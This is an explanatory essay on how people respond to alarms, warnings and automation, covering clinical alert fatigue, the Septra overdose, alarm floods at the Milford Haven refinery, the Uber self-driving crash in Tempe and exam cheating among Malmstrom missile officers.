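A hospital study did not find the same connection between the number of warnings doctors received and how often they overrode them. In *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014) followed 461 doctors in a large teaching hospital system for four days. The doctors entered 18,354 medication orders, saw 2,455 interaction and allergy warnings and overrode 93% of them. The number of warnings a doctor received explained only 3% of the variation in override rates (R² = 0.03, p = 0.41). Bryant and colleagues concluded that alert fatigue did not seem to contribute to the overrides.

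The doctors saw an average of only 1.3 of these warnings a day, so the study could hardly have detected the effect of a heavy load and can't show that dozens of warnings a day are harmless. They also overrode 93% of the warnings, which left little room for the busiest doctors to override a larger share.

Doctors will override nearly every warning even when the load isn't heavy. Doctors at every stage of their careers may have thought the warnings were poor, even though their hospital had already made intensive efforts to improve them. This explanation is more likely than a habit formed by years of earlier warnings, because such a habit should make senior doctors override more than trainees, and Bryant and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups.

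The two studies also counted warnings over different periods. Ancker and colleagues found the fall when several reminders appeared during the same visit, while Bryant and colleagues added up each doctor's warnings over four days. Several reminders at once may well be harder to weigh than the same number spread over several days.

### Measuring alert fatigue

Disagreements like this one are hard to resolve because few researchers specify what counts as alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examines 22 systematic reviews of alerts aimed at doctors. Only one review had a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. That measure assumes that a large number of alerts makes people respond badly, which is what researchers need to test. Ten of the 22 reviews reported override rates, and only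 three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

Ray and colleagues explain that using the wrong measure can lead to the wrong remedy. Doctors who are too fatigued to tell warnings apart would probably override every type at a similar rate. In one study that Ray and colleagues discuss, doctors overrode other types of warning more often than drug-interaction warnings, but their overrides of drug-interaction warnings were the most often inappropriate. This suggests that the doctors were choosing between warnings and underestimating one kind. If so, explaining the severity of interactions more clearly might help more than cutting the number of warnings, which could remove some valid ones.

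Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a sustained and statistically significant fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after accounting for other causes. This is a clear improvement on the override rate, which treats a doctor's correct dismissal of a false warning as a sign of fatigue. They stress that nobody has yet tested the definition.

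The share of appropriate responses can mislead when most warnings are false. Suppose 10 of 100 warnings are valid. In the first year, doctors act on eight valid warnings and ten false ones, so 88 of their responses are appropriate. A year later, they act on two valid warnings and dismiss the rest, so 92 are appropriate. The measure has improved, although the doctors now miss eight dangers instead of two. A hospital would have to count responses to valid warnings separately to see the problem.

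It can also be hard to establish a baseline. Ray and colleagues assume that fatigue takes time to build up, which would let researchers first measure how people respond to warnings before they are fatigued. A hospital that has used the same software for ten years has no such baseline unless experts judged overrides from the beginning.

### The Septra overdose

In July 2013, 16-year-old Pablo Garcia went into the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, for a routine colonoscopy. According to HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015), he had a rare genetic disease that leads to frequent infections. He took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day to prevent them. Robert Wachter, who ran the division of hospital medicine there, described what went wrong in his book *The Digital Doctor*, and the blog Isegoria reprints long passages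 of it.

The trouble started with two hospital policies. Doctors had to order drugs by body weight for children under 40 kilograms, and Pablo weighed 38.6. Jenny Lucca, the doctor who admitted him, ordered 5 milligrams per kilogram, which the computer calculated as 193 milligrams. But a Septra tablet contains 160 milligrams, and a second policy barred the pharmacist from approving an order that differed from the tablet size by more than 5%. The pharmacist, Benjamin Chan, texted Lucca and asked her to reorder the correct dose, 160 milligrams.

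Lucca reopened the order, typed "160" and clicked "Accept". For a child of Pablo's weight, the box for units defaulted to milligrams per kilogram. She had therefore ordered

160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg

or about 38½ tablets.

A pop-up warning appeared when the overdose was entered, according to EyeWorld. Lucca, the doctor, had dozens of other tasks waiting and let the order stand. The order then went back to Chan, the pharmacist. O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist* describes how a pharmacist had to approve every order before it could pass from a doctor to a nurse. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) reports that staff saw the right number and missed the wrong unit. The number was the one Chan had asked for, and he approved the order. The Hospitalist reports that a person let the dose stand each time the system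 flagged it.

The order went next to a $7 million pharmacy robot, which packed all the tablets as a single dose and put barcodes on the packets. Rough Type comments that a pharmacist or technician filling the order by hand would almost certainly have noticed something wrong.

The World (2016) reports that the dose seemed large to Brooke Levitt, the nurse that night, and that she thought of asking the head nurse but did not because the head nurse was busy. Instead she scanned a barcode, and the computer confirmed the dose. She wondered whether Pablo was in a research programme. The tablets filled half a cup, and he swallowed them all.

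Shortly after midnight, Pablo complained of numbness and tingling. About six hours after the dose, a senior trainee doctor looked through his record and saw the number of tablets. The city's poison control centre had never heard of such a large accidental overdose of any antibiotic, and could suggest little except watching him closely. He then had a major seizure and stopped breathing. Staff called an emergency team, and he survived.

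Levitt took false reassurance from the barcode scan, which could check only that the tablets matched the order, not that the order was right. The same false reassurance weakened the whole chain of checks. If a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse each miss one error in ten, and they check independently, all three will miss only one error in a thousand. If the pharmacist and the nurse instead assume that the earlier checks were sound, the rate can rise towards one in ten.

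People often cite the case as an example of alert fatigue, and it may be one. But Lucca had just typed the number a pharmacist gave her and believed she had ordered a single tablet. A warning about the dose would have looked like a mistake to her even if it had been the first of the day. The Hospitalist attributes the outcome to everyone's trust in the electronic record. One case can't show how much was due to earlier warnings and how much to her good reason for thinking this one was wrong.

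The default unit also spared doctors a decision. The designers could have left the box blank, which would have made Lucca stop and choose between milligrams and milligrams per kilogram. That was the one choice that would have drawn her attention to the error. Wachter writes that few systems leave the box blank because of all the extra clicks.

### The explosion at Milford Haven

Control room alarms can be accurate and still be useless. On 24 July 1994, lightning struck near the Milford Haven oil refinery in Wales and disrupted its processes. Liquid began to build up in a knock-out vessel, a tank that separates liquid from gas. Several operators failed to notice this over the next few hours, and the vessel overfilled and the plant exploded.

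HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, states that the staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours beforehand. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, by a former inspector at the agency, gives the figures from its investigation. For much of that time a new alarm arrived every two or three seconds. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms:

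11 × 60 ÷ 275 = 2.4 seconds per alarm

If they had divided the work perfectly, each would have had 4.8 seconds.

Suppose an operator needs ten seconds to read an alarm and decide whether it matters. Two operators who never paused could then read 132 of the 275 alarms, slightly under half. They would have no time left to work out the cause, choose a response and carry it out, and 25 more alarms would arrive every minute. Being well rested might make an operator a little faster, but it wouldn't double the number of alarms they could read.

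Experience would not have helped the operators much either. A doctor can learn that a certain warning is usually false and give it less attention, but in a plant upset one fault can push dozens of readings out of range, so many of the alarms are correct. Most of them report effects of the fault that the operator needs to find. The operators could at least have started with the most serious alarms if the system had identified them, but most of the refinery's 2,040 alarms had "high" priority, including many that only gave information.

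The damage cost about £48 million to repair. The investigators recommended that operators be able to tell safety-critical alarms from the rest, and that plants limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor. They also advised against making a plant's ultimate safety depend on an operator's response to an alarm.

### How many alarms an operator can answer

Engineers have since agreed on numbers. Their main British guide, usually called EEMUA 191, first came out in 1999 with the agency's support, and its fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). There are also American and international standards, and HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* recognises the British version of the international one as good practice.

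The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects limits on alarm rates. An operator should receive about one alarm every ten minutes on average when the plant is running steadily, and no more than ten in any ten minutes during an upset. A higher rate is an alarm flood, which ends only when the rate drops below five alarms in ten minutes.

| | Alarms in ten minutes | Seconds per alarm |
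|---|---|---|
| Target for steady running | About 1 | About 600 |
| Limit for the worst ten minutes | 10 | 60 |
| Esso's Longford gas plant, one 12-hour shift | 118 | 5 |
| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes | 250 | 2.4 |

The Longford figure comes from a shift in which investigators counted 8,500 alarms. Even on an ordinary day, the operators there dealt with three or four hundred, more than twice the target.

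The target for steady running is based on how long an operator needs to deal with an alarm. The IChemE Safety Centre allows ten minutes on average to evaluate the situation, correct it and see the reading start to recover before the next alarm. This reasoning does not assume that the operator is tired. The limit for upsets is harder to justify this way because it leaves a minute for each alarm. That is enough only if several alarms share a cause or some can wait.

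For that reason the standards also limit how many alarms can be rated urgent. About 80% of the alarms that sound should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If 275 alarms had followed that pattern, about 14 would have been high priority, and two operators might have managed to read all of those.

A plant can meet a target for its average alarm rate and still have a flood of alarms. One alarm every ten minutes comes to 144 a day, and a plant could meet that target with 100 alarms in one hour and 44 in the other 23. The standards therefore also limit floods to less than 1% of the time. But 1% of a 30-day month is 7.2 hours, so a plant could have a five-hour flood like the one at Milford Haven and still meet that limit. Such a flood would, however, exceed the limit on alarms in the worst ten minutes.

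These limits do not transfer easily to doctors. The typical clinician in Ancker and colleagues' study received about four reminders and warnings per visit. If a visit lasts 20 minutes, that is two every ten minutes, or twice the target for a control room, but a vaccine reminder takes much less work than a failing pump. Bryant and colleagues' doctors were well below that target and still overrode 93% of their warnings. Limiting the number of warnings would not have helped them unless the remaining ones were more worth reading.

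## Why do people stop watching a machine that usually works?

The operators at Milford Haven got a new alarm every few seconds, but an operator whose plant has run smoothly for months has to watch for a fault that may not come this year.

### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force found that radar operators on long patrols were missing submarines that showed on their screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a blank clock face. A pointer moved round it in equal steps, one every second, and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Volunteers watched alone for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double jump. Each half-hour contained twelve double jumps among roughly 1,800 movements. On average, people missed about two of the twelve in the first half-hour and slightly more than three in each half-hour after that.

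The vigilance decrement therefore set in early and then levelled off. It wasn't complacency, because the volunteers had no software to rely on and knew that double jumps would come.

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, applied such findings to industrial control rooms. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, leaving the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, and somebody also has to notice if the alarm fails.

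Mackworth's volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the double jumps in their last half-hour, so Bainbridge went too far in calling this kind of monitoring impossible. But the volunteers had a jump to find every two or three minutes, while a serious plant fault may come once in several years. Even at the volunteers' rate, an operator would miss about one serious fault in four, which few plants could accept.

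Taking over is hard because skills fade without use. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be out of practice at running the plant by hand, and will have to do it when something has already gone wrong. Checking the computer's decisions is also hard, because the computer may use more information than a person can, and work faster. The operator can then judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it makes little sense to rely on that judgement to check the computer.

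According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), Bainbridge's first irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution becomes. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary with the same title as Bainbridge's paper, applies the half-hour limit to drivers who are supposed to take over from a self-driving car in an emergency.

### An experiment with imperfect software

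In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested whether people watch less because a machine is doing the work, which Mackworth's clock could not show. Forty people used a flight simulation on a desktop computer in four 30-minute sessions. They had to keep a marker on a target by hand and manage the aircraft's fuel while software monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The software missed some malfunctions, and people had to catch those themselves.

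The researchers varied the share of malfunctions that the software caught. That share stayed at a little under nine in ten for some people and a little over half for others. For the rest, it switched between the two every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people using software whose reliability stayed constant caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths for people using software whose reliability kept changing.

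People seem to have watched poorly because the software's performance stayed the same, rather than because they were overconfident in good software. They watched poorly even at the lower level of reliability, where steady software missed nearly half of the malfunctions. They may have settled early on a way to divide their effort and had no reason to change it.

In a second part of the study, monitoring was the only task. People caught the failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the software was. The people who missed failures while flying could probably have seen them too, but they were busy with the other tasks.

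Mackworth's volunteers also had a single task, but they did get worse at it. The results may differ because the simulation sessions lasted only 30 minutes, about as long as it took the volunteers to start getting worse. The simulation experiment doesn't show how someone watching one quiet screen would do after four hours.

### Competition for attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute these results to competition for attention. A person with several tasks attends to the ones that must be done by hand and pays less attention to the one the software seems to be handling. If nothing goes wrong, the person has no reason to watch closely again, and may look even less the next day. If the system rarely fails, this could continue for years without the person ever deciding to stop watching.

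Research has found that simple practice does not remove complacency, which makes sense if people mostly practise while the software is working. Training and instructions don't prevent automation bias either. It affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second person won't necessarily prevent it.

People's expectations of a machine also influence whether they watch it. A busy person has to choose what to neglect, and probably won't neglect the task that seems most likely to go wrong, so limited attention can't be the whole explanation.

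In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants in total, looking for causes other than excessive trust. One cause is the effort of checking. People are more likely to accept output that is hard to verify, such as a company sales forecast that may take a day to check, than a short invoice total they can check in seconds. Another is a lack of knowledge. People with little professional experience and little understanding of AI are more easily reassured, sometimes by explanations that designers add to help them judge the output.

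Romeo and Conti also cite an earlier review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that found automation bias in people who had only one task. Mental load mattered more than the number of tasks. This qualifies the 1993 result, since many single tasks are harder than watching a few gauges. However, Romeo and Conti treat automation bias and complacency as the same thing, and they focus on people who make decisions after receiving a computer's advice. Their findings apply less directly to someone who watches a process run.

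### When is it sensible not to look?

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, object to the word "complacency" because it implies a judgement of the operator. They cite Neville Moray, who argued that the problem often lies in the automated tool.

Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki developed the objection in 2000. An operator with many instruments can't watch them all at once. The best strategy is to check each one as often as its behaviour and importance warrant. That means checking a very reliable instrument rarely, so even a sensible operator will miss some failures.

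Suppose that a machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any one job, and that a failure costs $100,000. The most that a single check can be worth is

1/10,000 × $100,000 = $10

The check is worth $10 only if it is certain to catch the failure in time to prevent all the damage. If it would catch only half of failures, it is worth $5. For an operator paid $30 an hour, a half-hour check costs $15, so even a perfect one is not worth making, while a two-minute check costs only $1 and is worth making. An operator who skips the half-hour check has therefore made the right decision, even on the one job in 10,000 that goes wrong.

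Operators rarely know the chance of failure. If it were 1 in 1,000, a perfect check would be worth $100, but an operator would have about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of doing 1,000 jobs without seeing a failure. Even a sensible person with a long clean record can badly underestimate what a check is worth. The operator also has to do the checking, while the loss from a failure often falls on somebody else.

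One missed failure proves little, but people may still check less often than they should. In the 1993 experiment, sensible people would have checked most when the software was always poor, least when it was always good, and at some rate in between when it alternated. Instead, people with alternating software did far better than those whose software was consistently good or consistently poor. Unpredictability may justify some extra checking, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

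Alberdi and colleagues also describe experiments by Linda Skitka and others, in which participants knew that an automated aid sometimes failed and that their other instruments never did. Many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it.

In 2008 Manzey, Elin Bahner and Anke-Dorothea Hüper built a simulated spacecraft life-support system in which software diagnosed faults, and recorded which readings people opened before accepting a diagnosis. People often opened fewer than they needed to confirm it. This direct record of checking is better evidence of complacency than a missed failure, but it isn't decisive, because fully confirming every diagnosis may not be worth the effort.

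People can also miss things when they don't trust the computer. Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays, and found that it led some readers to make more errors on some cases, even though users reported mistrusting it. One possible reason is that dismissing false prompts leaves less time to search the rest of the image, a problem that telling readers to be less trusting would not fix.

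### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the operator and the software did, down to fractions of a second.

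On its mapped routes, the car changed lanes, overtook, turned and stopped at lights without help. Uber required the operator to monitor the road and the software, with hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and to note unusual events on a tablet. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself.

The system first detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away.

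| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification of Herzberg | What the software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Predicted no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between the last two predictions |
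| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then predicted travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Found her partly in the car's path and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Found her fully in the car's path and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its past movement, but it discarded that history whenever it changed the object's classification. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software treated her as a new object after each change. It also could not predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk would cross because they wanted to reach the other side. Uber's operator training covered people who crossed this way, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely.

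Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator during that second. If the car could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits after the delay, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, but did not brake hard to soften the impact. In Tempe, the alert came when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

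Uber dealt with false alarms by leaving the real emergencies to a person who had not needed to touch the controls for 19 minutes, an arrangement Bainbridge had warned against.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later tested this braking in simulations of 20 versions of Herzberg's path. It avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulations assumed ideal sensors.

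### Where the operator looked

The car had a camera that faced the driver's seat. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone before setting off. The phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on an earlier pass along the same road.

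In the last three minutes or so before the impact, Vasquez looked down 23 times, and seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds. The last one began about six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but it recorded no input from her at the time.

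The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, 243 feet from where it hit Herzberg. The NTSB also calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that point. This estimate is cautious, because the car needed about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph and still had about 120 feet left after 1.9 seconds, so the driver could have waited roughly another 0.8 seconds.

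Even so, a driver had less than three seconds after the curve to notice Herzberg, decide what to do and brake. An operator can't do this job with occasional checks, however well timed. A look every few minutes may be enough for a slow process in a chemical plant, but at 45 mph a three-second glance at a phone can take up all the time the driver has to react.

Tiredness doesn't explain what happened. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, and Vasquez had been driving for only about 45 minutes that evening. The vigilance decrement fits poorly too. The show started streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so she had something else to watch before her attention had time to drift.

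The NTSB calls her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. If that is right, the complacency probably developed over her months in the job. Suppose that one trip in 100 needed an operator to prevent a crash. About 48% of operators with her experience of 73 trips (0.99⁷³) would then never have faced such an emergency. They might reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that the car could drive safely without them.

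The $10 calculation doesn't justify Vasquez looking at the phone, because it applies only when checking takes effort that a person could put to better use. Vasquez's whole job was to watch the road, and doing so would have meant missing only part of a television show.

### One operator instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop from the passenger seat. Uber then installed a tablet that made the recording simpler and gave both jobs to the driver. The company told investigators that the change let it increase the number of test cars. Vasquez had begun her training for the passenger's job and switched to working alone that October, about five months before the crash.

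The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of safety. A second person might have spotted Herzberg, and would also have reminded the driver of the job. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about teams gives reason to doubt that two people would always have kept watch. But the driver would have found it awkward to stream a television show for a whole trip beside a colleague, and that may have mattered more than having a second person watch the road.

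Uber could have found the problem from its own recordings. It banned phone use at the wheel and had a camera pointed at every operator, but managers seldom checked the videos, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and the company retrained nine and dismissed nine. The true number of operators breaking the rule was probably higher, because managers checked so few videos. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash, and she had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

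The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road, because she was distracted by her phone, as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all of them to an inadequate safety culture. Visual Expert, a human factors website, finds it surprising that the NTSB still put the operator first after accepting how badly people monitor automation. The criticism has some merit, because if nearly anyone would eventually stop watching, a company that relies on watching should expect accidents. But Vasquez also chose to start a television show, which many people who lose concentration do not do, and an account that leaves out that choice would be incomplete as well.

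Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) notes that Uber had announced the sale of its self-driving division in 2020, for $4 billion.

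### Partly automated cars

Vasquez was a trained employee in an experimental car. Many ordinary drivers now do a milder version of the same job, in cars that steer and adjust their speed but need the driver to watch constantly. The NTSB had already investigated fatal and non-fatal crashes of such cars. It cited driver inattention and overreliance on the automation in the probable causes of two of them, at Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. In later testimony to the US Senate about the Tempe crash, the NTSB urged policymakers not to ignore the risks of partial automation in their eagerness for fully self-driving cars.

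Crash investigations can't show how common the problem is, because they start from cases in which something went wrong. In a study published in 2021, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded volunteers' everyday driving for four weeks. By the end, drivers of a Volvo that helped with steering were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel or using a phone. Only about ten people drove the Volvo. But they rested between trips, so tiredness and the vigilance decrement are unlikely to explain a change that built up over weeks.

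## Does following mechanical rules make people complacent?

An insurance clerk who follows a script can stop thinking about whether the steps suit the case, even though the clerk can't let their attention wander as easily as the driver of a partly automated car can.

The evidence that following rules makes people complacent is much weaker than the evidence on monitoring. Most of it comes from laboratory tasks that only resemble the clerk's job, or from workplaces where many other factors could have affected the results, rather than from comparing the exceptions people miss with and without a script.

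### Four ways rote work might dull attention

Boredom is the most obvious way that following mechanical rules could make people complacent. In 1997 the psychologist Ian Robertson and colleagues published a test that is fairly close to rote work. Digits appear on a screen, about one a second, and the person presses a key for every digit except 3. People often press for the 3 as well, and they tend to speed up just before they do. They know the rule, but they have stopped applying it to each digit. However, the test takes only a few minutes, so it measures lapses of attention better than boredom. People taking the test also know the exception in advance, while a clerk at work has to recognise one that nobody mentioned.

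People may also feel less responsible for a result when someone else decided what they should do. In 2016 Emilie Caspar and colleagues reported an experiment in which volunteers could harm another person, for example with a mild electric shock. Each key press produced a tone a fraction of a second later. Volunteers judged that gap longer when an experimenter had ordered the press than when they had chosen it freely, which psychologists take as a sign that they felt less in control of the outcome. An order from someone in the room is probably a stronger influence than a script, and the experiment didn't test whether people noticed less. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites a study in which making people accountable to others reduced automation bias.

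Judgement may also fade if people don't use it. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Handling an unusual insurance claim also takes thinking, but the pilots were out of practice because software had done the work, not because they had followed a script.

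Finally, an employer may reward people for a record of perfect compliance but not for noticing problems. The best-documented example comes from the people who look after nuclear missiles.

### The missile crews at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the US Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly exams. They belonged to the crews that monitor intercontinental missiles and would launch them if ordered.

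*Identifying Key Workplace Stressors Affecting Twentieth Air Force* (Hardison, Rhodes and colleagues, 2014), a RAND Corporation study, describes the job of missile launch officers. Two officers spend 24 hours in a sealed underground capsule, running routine checks on the weapons and responding to alarms and exercises. One can sleep if nothing requires both. An officer does about eight of these shifts a month, and each takes about 48 hours including travel, briefings and compulsory rest. Officers also attend three classes a month, take a test and complete a session in a simulator.

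The Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps* describes the checklist routines as typically unvarying and boredom as the crews' day-to-day enemy. This may overstate how quiet the work was, since according to Hardison and colleagues, unplanned events could come up often enough during a shift to cut into the officers' sleep.

The pass mark in the exams was 90%, but officers felt they had to score 100% every time. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), Air Force secretary Deborah Lee James said that in some cases promotions had depended on the scores alone.

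Even an excellent officer could not have met that standard honestly for long. Suppose a test has 30 questions and an officer has a 98% chance of getting each one right. The officer will pass more than 99% of the time, but the chance of a perfect score is only

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

The chance of twelve perfect scores in a year of monthly tests is less than one in a thousand (0.55¹²).

Investigators found the cheating by accident while searching officers' phones for evidence of drug use. Four officers were at the centre of a ring that shared test material by text message, and the messages suggested that cheating might have started as early as November 2011. By late March 2014, the Air Force had implicated 100 officers. Lieutenant General James Holmes, who led the main investigation, reviewed 88 cases and found misconduct in 79.

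Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* lists what those 79 had done. Sixty-seven had received answers or other test information, and 28 of these had also sent answers. Four had only sent answers, three had asked for material but had not received it, and five had known about the cheating but had not reported it. The base had roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014), so the 79 were about four in ten of them.

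### Drudgery, fear or leadership?

The officers could have passed without cheating. Lowther (2015), a member of the investigating team, writes in *A year later* that none of them cheated in order to pass an exam. A retest of the whole missile force supports this. *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that 95.6% of 472 officers passed, in line with past results.

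Drudgery alone is therefore a poor explanation. Officers who had stopped caring could have settled for 90%, but these officers risked their careers for the last few marks. Fear of an imperfect score explains this much better, because crew members believed that any error would attract attention from senior officers and could end their careers. Drudgery may still have contributed indirectly. The Center for Public Integrity reports that officers needed perfect scores to win promotion to jobs above ground, so those who disliked working in the capsule had more reason to want them.

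Commanders' decisions had caused the fear. Holmes blamed what his report called an unrealistic "zero defect" culture, and commanders who micromanaged their crews in pursuit of it. Some leaders also seem to have tolerated the cheating. The Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership* reports that 60.2% of missile officers in the investigation's survey agreed to some extent that their squadron's leaders knew about improper behaviour. The investigation found no commander who knew about the cheating at Malmstrom, but the Air Force removed nine leaders there, and the wing commander resigned.

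Lowther traces the pressure back to the years after the Cold War, when the missile force lost staff, money and much of its sense of purpose. Overworked crews made mistakes, and the Air Force responded with stricter inspections, which put the crews under more strain.

Some evidence for this diagnosis predated the scandal. About a year before it broke, Hardison and colleagues held focus groups with 127 people from the three missile bases. Participants complained of "a culture of fear and perfectionism", micromanagement and badly designed incentives.

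The pressure existed at all three bases, yet investigators found cheating only at Malmstrom. If the cheating was confined to one base, something local must have mattered too, perhaps the ring of four officers. But the investigators relied partly on asking crews at the other two bases what they knew, and officers who feared for their careers had good reason not to tell them.

None of this shows that the officers were inattentive on duty, but the cheating made inattention or ignorance harder to find, because commanders could no longer tell from a perfect score who needed more training. A better sign of complacency came from Minot, a missile base in North Dakota, where a commander ordered crews in 2013 to stop leaving blast doors open while they slept. Veterans told the Center for Public Integrity that this had long been common, despite the obvious security risk. The crews probably came to see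 closing the door as a formality, since nothing had happened when they left it open.

### Surgical checklists

Researchers can test this more directly in hospitals, where they can count patient deaths. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and the planned operation. Staff complete it in three stages (sign-in, time-out and sign-out). If following a fixed list seriously dulled their attention, patients should do worse after a hospital adopts the checklist.

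In 2009 a study of eight hospitals around the world reported that patients did much better after the hospitals introduced a surgical safety checklist. The World Health Organization estimated that the checklist could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and thousands of hospitals adopted it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined what happened when a whole province adopted checklists within about two years. Ontario's health ministry had required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one.

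| | Eight-hospital study (2009) | Ontario study (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Deaths before the checklist | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% |

The Ontario study covered more than 215,000 operations in the three months before and the three months after each hospital introduced its checklist. The odds of death afterwards were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. A modest benefit is quite possible. If the checklists caused the whole fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65%, they prevented about 64 deaths in three months. But the data rule out anything like the halving seen in 2009.

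They also give little support to the idea that checklists made staff careless, since deaths did not rise. The odds of a complication after day surgery did rise, to about two and a half times their earlier level, once hospitals had a checklist. But Urbach and colleagues tested many subgroups and took complications from administrative records, which are less reliable than patients' charts.

### Ticks without checks

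The result in Ontario may have been disappointing because staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals there reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial, which The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reprints in part.

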